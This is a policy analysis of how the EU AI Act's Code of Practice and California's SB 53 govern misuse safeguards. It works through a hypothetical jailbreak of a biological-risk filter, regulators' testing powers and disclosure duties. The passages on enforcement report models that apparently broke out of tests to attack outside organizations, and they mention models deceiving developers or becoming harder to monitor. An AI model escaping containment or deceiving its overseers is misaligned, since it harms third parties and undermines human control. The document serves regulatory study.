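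The final rule on safeguards drops the phrase "state of the art", but the first recital brings much of that standard back, which makes the loss less serious. The final wording is also stronger than the draft in one respect, because Measure 5.1 requires filters to resist attack. The draft's measures on safety mitigations did not mention jailbreaks or fine-tuning attacks, so a company could have argued that a filter was enough because it was modern.

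The security requirements changed in the opposite direction. The draft set the goal at "SL3", a security level defined by the research organization RAND, and let companies choose how to meet it. The final Code lets companies set their own goal, as long as it covers at least the minimum attacker, but prescribes more of the measures for reaching it.

The third draft had already dropped two firmer requirements from the second. One would have put all companies' tiers on a "fixed and comparable scale", making it much easier to see whether one company tolerated more biological risk than another. The drafters removed it because it contradicted the freedom they had given companies to define tiers differently. They also removed numerical performance indicators, many of which they thought companies could game.

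Opinion is less neatly divided on the change to the required tier. In its assessment, *GPAI Code of Practice*, the Dutch organization ALLAI, which took part in the drafting consultations, welcomed the removal of the "unacceptable" tier because it feared that companies would act only when a model was about to reach it. But under the old wording, each company also had to write down a level of danger that it would not tolerate without good safeguards. The final Code still bans companies from proceeding with unacceptable risk, but a company's highest tier may now be only a point at which it adds another safeguard.

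### The objection that companies set their own standard

ALLAI mainly objects that commercial companies decide which dangers the public has to accept. It regards every systemic risk as unacceptable and wants a company that releases a model despite such a risk to show what public benefit justifies it. Treating every systemic risk as unacceptable goes further than the AI Act, which requires providers to mitigate systemic risks and so seems to allow for some remaining risk. The objection to companies deciding is harder to answer, because a company that finds its model too dangerous can either improve the safeguards or relax the criteria for acceptable risk.

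In other dangerous industries, regulators make this choice instead of companies. Henry Papadatos, in *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (AI Frontiers, 2025), gives the example of US aviation, where the regulator limits catastrophic failures to fewer than one per billion flight hours, or about one per 114,000 years of continuous flight. Papadatos wants regulators to set similar limits for AI eventually, but accepts that the methods for managing AI risk are still too immature to do so for every risk. Aviation regulators can draw on long records of component failures, but nobody has comparable data on how often a jailbroken chatbot leads to a biological attack.

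Papadatos still sees the tiers as a useful improvement, because a company has to choose them before it knows how its next model will perform. It can't quietly decide, as a release date approaches, that a worrying test result is tolerable. Measure 1.3 weakens the commitment by letting a signatory update its framework, but the signatory must record what it changed and why, and give the AI Office the new version within five business days of approving it. A company that raised a tier the week before a release would therefore leave clear evidence of the change.

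The Code also requires each signatory to justify its tiers and explain how they keep the risk acceptable. This is somewhat circular, because the glossary defines acceptance criteria as whatever criteria a signatory uses to decide whether a risk is acceptable. Even so, a company would struggle to defend a biological tier so high that a model could help novices through most of the work without reaching it. Commitment 1 also requires the framework as a whole to be state of the art, so a company with much looser tiers than its competitors would have to explain the difference. This comparison helps less if all the companies are lenient, and ALLAI points out that the Code largely formalizes what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were already doing.

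The AI Office normally receives the full framework at least a week before release. It usually receives the Model Report, which contains the justification for the particular model, by the day of release. It can therefore question a weak tier, but the Code does not require its approval. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* that the AI Office is enforcing definitions it has little power over. Companies decide what "safe" means and when they have tested enough, and nobody makes them disclose these as decisions. Martino Lena proposes classifying such choices publicly, which would expose them without dictating them. The Code already obliges companies to justify some of these choices to the AI Office, so the proposal's main benefit would be to let outsiders compare them.

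Another reply is that signatories have agreed to interpret the Code by its purpose, which is to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) shows how such a reading works. It considers the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and the purpose, together with general principles of EU law, including proportionality and *effet utile*, the principle that a rule should have practical effect. The report covers only Commitment 8, on who within a company is responsible for risk. There seems to be no official equivalent for Commitments 4 and 5, but the same method can be applied to them.

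The ordinary meaning of "sufficiently robust" leaves the level of protection open, and the surrounding text refers back to the company's own criteria. The text's purpose and practical effect rule out criteria so loose that no safeguard could ever fail them, and proportionality calls for stronger protection where the possible harm is mass casualties. These principles do not set a numerical threshold. If one company requires its safeguards to resist expert attack for 50 hours and another requires 200, the first company's standard would not clearly be too low under a reading based on the text's purpose.

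The criticism is therefore partly right. The Code gives the AI Office good grounds to reject a missing, absurd or hastily altered tier, but weaker grounds to reject a lenient one. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published by the nonprofit research group GovAI in October 2026, likewise found that companies have "considerable discretion" over how they evaluate and report biological risks. Two of its recommendations would help address this weakness. Companies would link each capability threshold to a named response, rather than the high-level description the Code accepts, and would report how well their safeguards withstand attempts at biological misuse. GovAI noted that some of its nine recommendations would need new guidance from the AI Office or a revised Code.

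### The example release under the Code

Suppose the developer in the example has signed the Code, and its framework contains a tier for models that give novices substantial help towards a biological weapon. Its February 2027 model has reached that tier.

No provision requires the output filter. But with neither the filter nor refusal training, the developer could not plausibly call the risk acceptable unless it restricted access very tightly. Refusal training alone would also be hard to defend, because the developer would need test results showing that it withstood jailbreaks without a second layer. In practice, the developer needs the filter or something equally strong, such as answering biological questions only for vetted researchers. It must describe its safeguards and their limitations to the AI Office in the Model Report, but it has to publish a summary only if this is necessary to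 assess or mitigate systemic risks.

The jailbreak that researchers report in April does not prove that the February release broke the Code. If the developer's testers attacked the filter for weeks with the best available techniques, and the researchers then invented a new technique, the developer may well have complied. If the researchers used a method already public in January, the developer probably failed to test the filter as Appendix 3.3 requires, and the filter was probably never "sufficiently robust".

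From April the developer has new duties even though nobody has been harmed. Measure 1.3 requires it to reassess its framework when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the framework's adequacy. One listed example is that safeguards "have become or are likely to become materially less effective". A jailbreak that defeats both safeguards on most dangerous requests closely fits this description. The developer must check whether it has followed the framework and whether the framework is still suitable.

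Under Measure 7.6, the developer must update a model's Model Report if something has materially undermined its reasons for calling the risk acceptable, and it must repeat the full risk assessment as part of the update. The listed grounds include developments suggesting that the earlier assessment was materially inaccurate, and "near misses", situations in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. Whether a jailbreak found by well-meaning researchers is a near miss is debatable, but the first ground applies either way.

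The jailbreak defeats the developer's only two safeguards, so the developer cannot argue successfully that its safety margin had already allowed for someone getting round the filter. That argument would be good if another safeguard, such as account monitoring, still kept the risk acceptable. Unless the developer can quickly show that the risk is acceptable, it must treat it as unacceptable under Measure 4.2. It would then have to repair the filter and, if that takes time, restrict or withdraw the model in the meantime.

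The developer should finish the updated Model Report within "a reasonable amount of time" after learning of the problem, and the AI Office must receive it within five business days of its internal approval. These deadlines are loose enough that a company could spend weeks on the assessment without clearly missing one. They do not entitle it to leave the model as it is, because Measure 4.2 allows a company to keep offering a model only while the risk is acceptable. The company can repair the model before finishing the report, because the Code requires a finished report before release only when a deliberate change to the model triggers the update, and here the jailbreak triggers it.

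The failure can also affect the developer's other models. If the developer had used the February model as a safe reference model to justify a lighter assessment of a smaller one, it could no longer rely on that comparison once it had reason to think the February model's risks were unacceptable. It would have six months to find another suitable reference model or complete the parts of the process it had skipped for the smaller model.

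## How the European AI Office can check safeguards

The AI Office gets most of its information about a model's safeguards from the company that built them. Signatories of the Code of Practice must send the Office their safety frameworks and a detailed report on each model without being asked. The European Commission, acting through the Office, can also demand further documents, test a model itself, require changes and impose fines. By early December 2026, it had publicly used only the mildest of these powers, requesting information.

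### What signatories send without a request

Under Measure 1.4 of the Code, a signatory must give the Office an unredacted copy of its framework. The Office can use it to see what the company has promised to do about a dangerous model, but not to check whether a particular filter works.

The Model Report is much more detailed. Under Measure 7.3, in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Code, a signatory must describe all its safety mitigations, explain how they meet the robustness rule in Measure 5.1, and state their limitations. It must also compare the model's risk with safeguards in place to its risk when testers have drawn out its abilities as fully as they can. A wide gap means the signatory is relying heavily on its safeguards, so the Office has more reason to examine them closely.

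Under Measure 7.2, the report also includes the company's detailed case that the risk is acceptable, including its safety margin, and the foreseeable conditions under which that case would fail. A developer that relies on a filter would almost certainly have to list a jailbreak that defeats it. If one of the listed conditions later occurs, the company has grounds to update the report under Measure 7.6.

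The report must also contain all evaluation results relevant to the risk and any available reports from outside evaluators, subject to confidentiality. For each relevant evaluation, the signatory supplies at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs. Five is very few for judging a filter. If 2 percent of attacks get through, the chance that five random samples include a successful attack is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10 percent. The Office would need about 150 samples for a 95 percent chance of seeing one. The Code entitles the Office to more than five samples only if it requests them.

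| What the signatory sends | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Framework, or an update to it | 5 business days after internal approval |
| Model Report | By release, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report |
| Updated Model Report | 5 business days after internal approval, with the same possible delay |
| First report of serious disruption to critical infrastructure | 2 days after learning of the model's involvement |
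| First report of a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days |
| First report of a death | 10 days |
| First report of serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

A company may use the 15-business-day delay only if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. The interim report must contain the case for acceptable risk but may omit the full description of safeguards and the test results. A model can therefore be on sale for three weeks while the Office has the company's argument but little of the evidence for it.

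After first reporting a serious incident, the company must send an update at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The final report must analyze the cause, including any way someone got around the safeguards. This analysis would be valuable evidence about a failed filter, but under the Code the company has to provide data on near misses only as background to a serious incident.

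A company that has not signed the Code does not have to give the Office a framework or Model Report in the form the Code sets out. The Office has to ask the company for most information about its safeguards, apart from reports of serious incidents.

### What outside evaluators and the public can see

The Office can use outside testing to check a company's claims. After release, Measure 3.5 requires a signatory to give "an adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market. They must also get its chain of thought, the reasoning text that some models write before answering, if available. Most usefully, they must get the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a "helpful-only" model that the developer has not trained to refuse. Evaluators can ask both versions the same biology question to help determine whether a poor answer is due to a lack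 of knowledge or a safeguard.

The company chooses these evaluators, under criteria it must publish, and the Code does not say how many are adequate. The duty also does not apply to a model that qualifies as similarly safe as, or safer than, an approved reference model. The company may not take legal or technical action against evaluators for testing or publishing, as long as they meet conditions such as following its disclosure procedure. That procedure can delay publication by at most 30 business days, unless a longer wait is exceptionally necessary, for instance because publication would materially increase the systemic risk. A working jailbreak for biological weapons requests would probably fall within this exception.

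The public is entitled to much less. Under Measure 10.2, a signatory publishes summaries of its framework and Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. It may remove details that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. A published summary of a Model Report must include a high-level description of the safeguards, but this could be a few sentences about a filter that is described over many pages in the confidential version. Independent researchers therefore have few specific claims to test.

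### What the Commission can demand

Article 91 gives the AI Office the power to request documents and information. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls this power the foundation of the enforcement system, because the Office cannot judge compliance without reliable information. Companies that sign the Code should have records for the Office to request, because Measure 10.1 requires them to keep a detailed description of their safeguards for at least 10 years after release, and to keep track of their key decisions on risk.

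A formal request also makes it riskier to mislead the Office. The European Commission's *Article 101* allows fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, but the clause that does so is about Article 91 requests. A Model Report does not answer such a request, so the clause might not cover a misleading report, although the report could still help to prove a breach of Article 55. The Office can avoid this uncertainty by formally requesting the same facts.

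Under *Article 92* of the EU AI Act, the Office may evaluate a model itself after consulting the board of member-state representatives. It may do so if a provider's information is not enough to assess compliance, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. Before asking for access, the Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about its internal testing and safeguards.

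The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Under the regulation, the AI Office's access can extend to the source code, the weights, the servers that host the model and everything the provider's own employees can reach. The Office could therefore test a model with and without its filter, which an ordinary customer cannot do. The Commission may also make the provider switch off logging of the tests where necessary to protect their integrity and confidentiality. Otherwise, the provider could read the test prompts and tune its filter to block them.

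The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing. When it assesses their independence, it must consider any contracts they have had with providers over at least the previous 12 months. Good testers of these models are scarce and many have worked for providers, so this rule may narrow the choice of experts considerably.

Under Article 93, the Commission can respond to a problem it has found by requiring corrective or risk-mitigation measures, as WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) notes, and it can restrict, withdraw or recall a model. As adopted in 2024, the article makes mitigation measures depend on an Article 92 evaluation that has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk. The Office would therefore normally have to test a model before it could order a better filter.

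The implementing regulation lets the Commission act faster by ordering interim measures before it opens formal proceedings. There must be an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests, but the Commission needs only a prima facie finding that the provider has broken the law. The measures can include keeping the model off the market. A provider might challenge this power in court, because the articles that authorize the regulation provide for "detailed arrangements" and "procedural safeguards", and a ban on sales is arguably more than either.

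The Commission can fine a provider that acted intentionally or negligently up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The provider gets at least 21 days to reply to the Commission's preliminary findings. For the developer in the example, with $2 billion in revenue, the maximum fine is about $60 million. The promised safeguard in the first section's illustration cost $10 million, so leaving it out would still save money on average unless the chance of being caught and fined $60 million were above one in six. Losing access to the EU market could cost far more than the fine, so the power to restrict or recall a model may be the stronger deterrent.

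### Enforcement from August to December 2026

The first requests, sent on 24 August, were titled "Simple request for information". Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers. In an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the Commission wanted to know how companies prevent theft of their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they use outside safety advice, and how they monitor use after release. She also said that the request did not go to every provider, because the Commission had already been in close contact with some of them.

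Monitoring and evaluator access are both relevant to misuse, but neither account mentions a question about how well filters withstand jailbreaks. Virkkunen emphasized theft, which is also what the Code's rules cover most specifically.

Euractiv reported that if a company does not answer a request, the Commission can send a second one and then impose a fine. Article 101 does not mention a second request, and Stan reported that refusing a request is enough for a fine. Sending a second request before a fine therefore appears to be the Commission's choice.

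Mätzler reports that the Office has also opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on other providers' models. The Code's drafters had asked for a whistleblower channel in 2025. The whistleblower tool could become one of the Office's better sources, because a company's own staff may notice a failing filter long before anyone outside does.

The cases that have gone furthest involve models that acted on their own during testing, rather than misuse by customers. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that Claude had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organizations. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October that the Commission had asked both companies for information. The Commission made the request after finding the documents they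 had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes reporting by Euronews.

According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked further questions in November about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

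On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic and might open them that month or in January. The Commission's spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). As of 6 December, there was no public sign of an Article 92 evaluation, an order to change a safeguard or a fine.

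It is uncertain whether the Act covers these incidents, as Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) noted in October. The Act exempts research, and both breaches happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment. The research exemption would not be an obstacle in a misuse case about a model already on sale. If the Commission loses the argument over research, it will learn little about how a court would interpret the duty to mitigate misuse.

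### Whether the Office can judge what it receives

*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that carries out evaluations had 36 staff in July 2026. A year earlier, the Code's drafters had called for 100 people in the Office's AI safety unit and 200 across the team implementing the Act. Even if the duties cover only the 5 to 15 providers that the drafters expected, 36 staff is about two to seven per provider, and each provider may release several models a year. The drafters also thought the Commission's pay and hiring rules put it at a disadvantage in recruiting compared with AISI, which hires from the leading companies although it has no regulation to enforce.

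The Commission has taken some steps to bring in expertise. It has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing, and its *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop about who is qualified and independent enough to evaluate these models. In the Commission's *Call for participants*, the AI Office sought experts' views on "embedded" evaluations. According to Martino Lena, Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside the companies. These teams could watch safeguards in operation, which is not possible when reviewing documents, but staffing them would require still more specialists.

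Extra staff would not fully answer the other criticism, that the Office judges safeguards by the companies' own definitions. Martino Lena gives an example from OpenAI's capability tests of its model GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI cautiously counted refusals as successes, on the assumption that the model was able to help but unwilling. A company that counted refusals as failures would report lower capability for a model that behaved identically. The Code requires signatories to explain how they scored their evaluations, so the Office could notice the difference, but it would have to rescore the results or repeat the tests to compare the two companies.

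In an open letter to EU leaders, three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, complain that the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. They urge the EU to build the capacity to verify claims such as evaluation results, as Uuk reports. They also want the Commission to follow up its information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market.

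In Dublin in October, Virkkunen publicly answered a charge of inaction by saying that the Office "has started enforcing these rules" and that the Commission would take "all necessary steps" to make companies comply. Her answer does little to address the staffing figures or the problem of definitions. The law gives the Commission a better answer on definitions, because Article 55 does not refer to a provider's own criteria, and in an Article 92 evaluation the Office can choose its own attackers, tasks and scoring. The shortage of staff is therefore the more serious weakness, since without enough skilled testers the Office will have to keep relying on the companies' measurements.

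### How the Office would learn of the jailbreak

Suppose again that the developer in the example has signed the Code. It released its model in February 2027, so the Office received the full Model Report by late March, even with the longest permitted delay. When the researchers find the jailbreak in April, the Office already has a description of the filter, the tests run on it and its known limits.

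Incident reporting probably won't alert the Office, since nobody has suffered harm. The duty to update the Model Report has no fixed deadline, and a developer that played down the jailbreak might claim that the risk was still acceptable and send nothing. The Code also requires a new report every six months on a company's most capable models. But it exempts models whose capabilities, tendencies and available tools have not changed, and the developer could argue that the jailbreak revealed an old weakness without changing the model.

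The researchers may therefore be the Office's best source. They could publish their findings or send them to the Office. An employee could use the whistleblower tool, and a company whose product uses the model could use its own reporting channel. The Office might also find the jailbreak in its own tests, but its few dozen staff cannot keep attacking every provider's filter.

Once the Office knows about the jailbreak, it would probably begin with an Article 91 request for the filter's test records, the date the developer learned of the jailbreak and a description of the repairs made. If the technique was already public in January, the records should show whether the developer's testers tried it. The Office could then evaluate the model itself with variations of the jailbreak to check that the developer has fixed the weakness rather than just blocked one prompt.

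If the evaluation confirmed a serious risk, the Commission could require the developer to reduce the risk, limit the model to vetted users or withdraw it from the EU market. The Commission would not have to prescribe a new filter, and the developer could propose another measure that worked. If the developer refused to act while the jailbreak was spreading, the Commission could try to impose interim measures without waiting for the evaluation.

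The jailbreak alone would not justify a fine, because it does not prove a breach. If the developer fixed the filter within days, the Commission would have little reason to pursue a fine. A developer that knew of the technique before release and sold the model anyway would find it much harder to show that it had not been negligent.

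## California's SB 53 and the duty to follow a published framework

California's SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. It doesn't require specific safeguards or set a maximum level of risk. Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can find a provider's safeguards inadequate even if the provider has kept all its promises. California's attorney general cannot make that argument under SB 53, so the content of a developer's framework matters more in California than in the EU.

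Governor Gavin Newsom approved SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025 (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025). It took effect at the start of 2026.

### Which developers and risks the law covers

*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the enacted text as reproduced in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the EU threshold. The count includes later fine-tuning, so a company can cross the threshold by continuing to train an existing model. Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a "frontier developer". A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties on safeguards apply only to large frontier developers,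 including the developer in the example.

Those duties concern "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do so by one of three routes:

- providing "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
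- acting "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evading the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to it. It also excludes publicly available information that can be found in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A fall in a company's share value does not count as property damage.

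The example model's help to novices fits the first route. "Expert-level" describes the quality of the assistance, so it does not matter that the user is a beginner. The fact that the same protocols appear in published papers may not be a full defense. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis written for legislators before the final votes, contrasts a search engine that leads someone to information about deadly pathogens with a model that combines the information and guides the user through making one. On that reasoning, the exclusion covers a passage copied from a textbook but not advice on why a particular experiment failed. The developer also can't rely on the fact that a rival's chatbot gives the same answers, because the other source can't be a foundation model. The EU Code is more lenient here, since it lets a company take other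 models on the market into account.

### Cyberattacks that a human directs

The second route leaves out much of the cyber misuse that safeguards are meant to prevent. It covers a cyberattack only if the model acts largely by itself, whereas assistance is enough for biological and other mass-casualty weapons. Suppose a criminal uses a model to find a flaw in a power company's network and write the attack code, then decides when to launch the attack. Because a human supervised the model throughout, the attack falls outside the definition however much damage it does.

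The EU Code covers both cases. It defines cyber offence as the risk of enabling large-scale attacks, including by making them much easier for malicious people to carry out. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, was also broader than SB 53. Its list of critical harms included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a model "conducting, or providing precise instructions for conducting" cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, according to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024).

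AI agents make the boundary harder to draw. If a criminal gives an agent one instruction and the agent spends two days choosing targets and breaking into them, the attorney general could argue that giving an order is different from overseeing how the agent carries it out. The developer could answer that a person who picked the goal and could stop the agent at any time had meaningful control. SB 53 does not define "meaningful". More attacks will fall under the law as agents need less supervision, but an attack may still fall outside it if the attacker checks on the agent every hour.

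A developer's framework therefore need not cover human-directed cyberattacks. If a developer includes a promise about them anyway, that promise may not be enforceable. The law defines a framework as protocols for managing catastrophic risks, so a developer that broke the promise could argue that it was never legally part of the framework.

### The duties and their kinds

| What the law requires | Who must do it | Kind of duty |
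|---|---|---|
| Write and publish a framework describing the developer's approach to ten subjects | Large frontier developers | Disclosure |
| Implement the framework and comply with it | Large frontier developers | Adherence |
| Review the framework at least yearly, and publish any material change with a justification within 30 days | Large frontier developers | Mainly disclosure |
| Publish a transparency report by the release of each new or substantially modified model | All frontier developers, with risk summaries from large ones | Disclosure |
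| Send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months | Large frontier developers | Disclosure, in confidence |
| Report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days | All frontier developers | Disclosure, in confidence |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its management | All frontier developers, with a further ban for large ones on such statements about following their frameworks | Disclosure |

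Three of the ten subjects in the framework concern misuse safeguards most directly. The developer must describe how it approaches "applying mitigations" in light of its risk assessments, how it reviews the adequacy of those mitigations when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company, and how it uses third parties to assess whether they are effective. SB 53 imposes no design duty or outcome duty for these safeguards.

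Once the developer has written its answers, the law requires it to follow them. If the framework requires a committee to review the filter's test results before every release, the developer breaks the law by releasing a model without that review.

The transparency report gives the public more information than the EU rules guarantee. Every frontier developer must publish basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and other steps they took under the framework. They can put all this in the "system card" that many companies already publish with a new model. But the law doesn't set a minimum level of detail for the summaries.

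Developers may redact these documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. A developer could reasonably remove a filter's list of blocked terms, for example. SB 1047 would have let the attorney general see the unredacted safety protocol on request. SB 53 does not provide that right, so the attorney general would need to use other investigative powers.

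The ban on misleading statements also covers a company's public statements outside the required documents, such as in a blog post. It exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. A company that sincerely claimed its filter stopped every dangerous request, but had barely tested it, would probably fail the reasonableness condition.

Incident reporting does little to reveal weak misuse safeguards. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm: theft of or tampering with a model's weights that results in death or injury, loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk that materializes. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A user's jailbreak therefore doesn't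 count until someone is hurt. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state found the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not meet the threshold for a critical safety incident.

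### How little a framework can promise

The law's wording supports a developer that wants to promise as little as possible. The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" mitigation, but the mitigations it describes do not have to be adequate, proportionate or up to date. It must also cover the developer's approach to incorporating industry best practices, though the developer does not have to adopt any particular one. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection told legislators that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these disclosures and that developers simply had to explain "whether and how" they deal with catastrophic risks. California courts sometimes consult committee analyses when a statute is unclear.

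An earlier version of SB 53 required a safety protocol describing "in specific detail" matters such as the developer's testing procedures, according to the official digests collected in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). The September 2025 amendments removed those words and required the description of an approach instead. A developer accused of vagueness could point out that the Legislature considered requiring detail and then removed the requirement.

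A framework must still meet some minimum standard. The law defines it as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". A single sentence promising to act responsibly is hardly a protocol, and a document that ruled out all mitigation would not meet the definition either. Courts must also interpret the law liberally in favor of its purposes. The attorney general could therefore argue that an empty framework is not a "compliant document", the term used in the penalty clause.

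That argument would work against a framework with almost nothing in it, but probably not against a weak one. Suppose a developer wrote that it trains models to refuse requests for help with biological weapons once the models pass a stated capability threshold, and that a senior manager reviews the test results before release. Because this is a protocol that describes mitigation, it would very likely satisfy the law, even though anyone familiar with jailbreaks would consider it poor protection. The developer could also set the threshold so high that none of its models reached it. The EU Code would require the developer to justify such a threshold to the AI Office, while California would only require it to describe how it defines and assesses the threshold.

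Publicity is the main pressure against thin frameworks. Journalists, customers and competitors can compare frameworks, and a company may be embarrassed if its own is noticeably thinner than others. A company that has signed the EU Code also has to prepare a stronger framework for Europe, though SB 53 does not require it to publish the same one in California. How detailed frameworks should be is still an open question in implementing the law, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a study from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

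A developer can also weaken its promises later without anyone's approval. It has to publish a material change and its reasons within 30 days, but the law does not require the reasons to be good. It is unclear which version binds the developer between the change and its publication. The developer could argue that it only has to follow the new version, while the attorney general could reply that the duty is to comply with a published framework and only the old version had been published at the time.

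### SB 1047 and the governor's veto

SB 53's lack of a minimum was a deliberate retreat from SB 1047, a bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener, that the Legislature passed in 2024. SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million. Before releasing one, a developer had to "take reasonable care to implement appropriate safeguards" against critical harm. It could not release the model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that the model would cause or materially enable such harm. The ban on release was an outcome duty. Under the duty of care, a court would have judged the developer's conduct by asking whether a careful company would have done more.

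The bill listed factors for judging reasonable care but named no particular misuse safeguard. The factors included the quality of the developer's safety protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, and how it compared with those of companies with similarly powerful models. The protocol had to state its requirements objectively and in enough detail for an outsider to tell whether the developer had met them, so a promise of "appropriate" filters would probably have been too vague.

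Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might prove equally dangerous. He also criticized the bill for ignoring whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, and for applying stringent standards to even basic functions of large systems. But he accepted that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted".

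Newsom had asked the academics and policy experts Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes to lead a working group on the subject. Its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), took no position on any bill but recommended a "trust but verify" approach. Under this approach, the state would rely on companies' knowledge of their own models and make sure that others could check their claims.

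The first half of that approach called for more disclosure. The report cited a 2024 index of 14 major developers, whose average score for openness about risk mitigations was only 31 percent. It also pointed to tobacco companies, which had suppressed research into the harm their products caused. But it described transparency as "often insufficient" without verification, partly because developers cannot disclose risks they do not understand themselves. It therefore called third-party assessment essential and urged legal protection for outside researchers who test models without the developer's permission.

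Senator Scott Wiener rewrote SB 53 around these recommendations in July 2025, according to his *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. The rewritten bill included yearly independent audits starting in 2030. The delay was intended to give the small AI auditing industry time to grow, according to an earlier analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The September amendments deleted the audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million.

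### What California gained and lost

The best argument for SB 53 is that, unlike SB 1047, it became law, so a large developer can now be penalized for breaking a published safety promise. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection records that Anthropic supported SB 53 and welcomed its use of disclosure in place of the "prescriptive technical mandates" Anthropic associated with the earlier bill. This contrast is overstated for misuse safeguards, because SB 1047 also let developers choose their safeguards. It was more prescriptive elsewhere, for instance in requiring that developers be able to shut a model down completely.

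Anthropic also argued that without the law, companies might cut back their safety programs to compete. SB 53 still allows a developer to cut back openly by publishing a weaker framework, but makes it harder to do so secretly because the developer must follow the framework it has published.

Another defense of SB 53 is that nobody yet knows which safeguards a law should require. Ziosi presents the law as a way to gather evidence for later laws while trusting companies to design their own practices. She also says this approach empowers government bodies to verify what companies claim. The law does gather evidence, but Ziosi overstates the power to verify. SB 53 lets the state receive reports and sue, but it gives no state body the power to test a model's safeguards or inspect the records of a company's own tests. Cuéllar, who helped lead the governor's working group and contributed to the Carnegie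 study, has since joined Anthropic.

Critics think the Legislature gave away too much. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that lawmakers had weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry. The committee's list of changes, which it said were meant to address opponents' concerns, supports the claim that the bill became weaker. According to Pho, Wiener has said that Newsom should have accepted the original bill.

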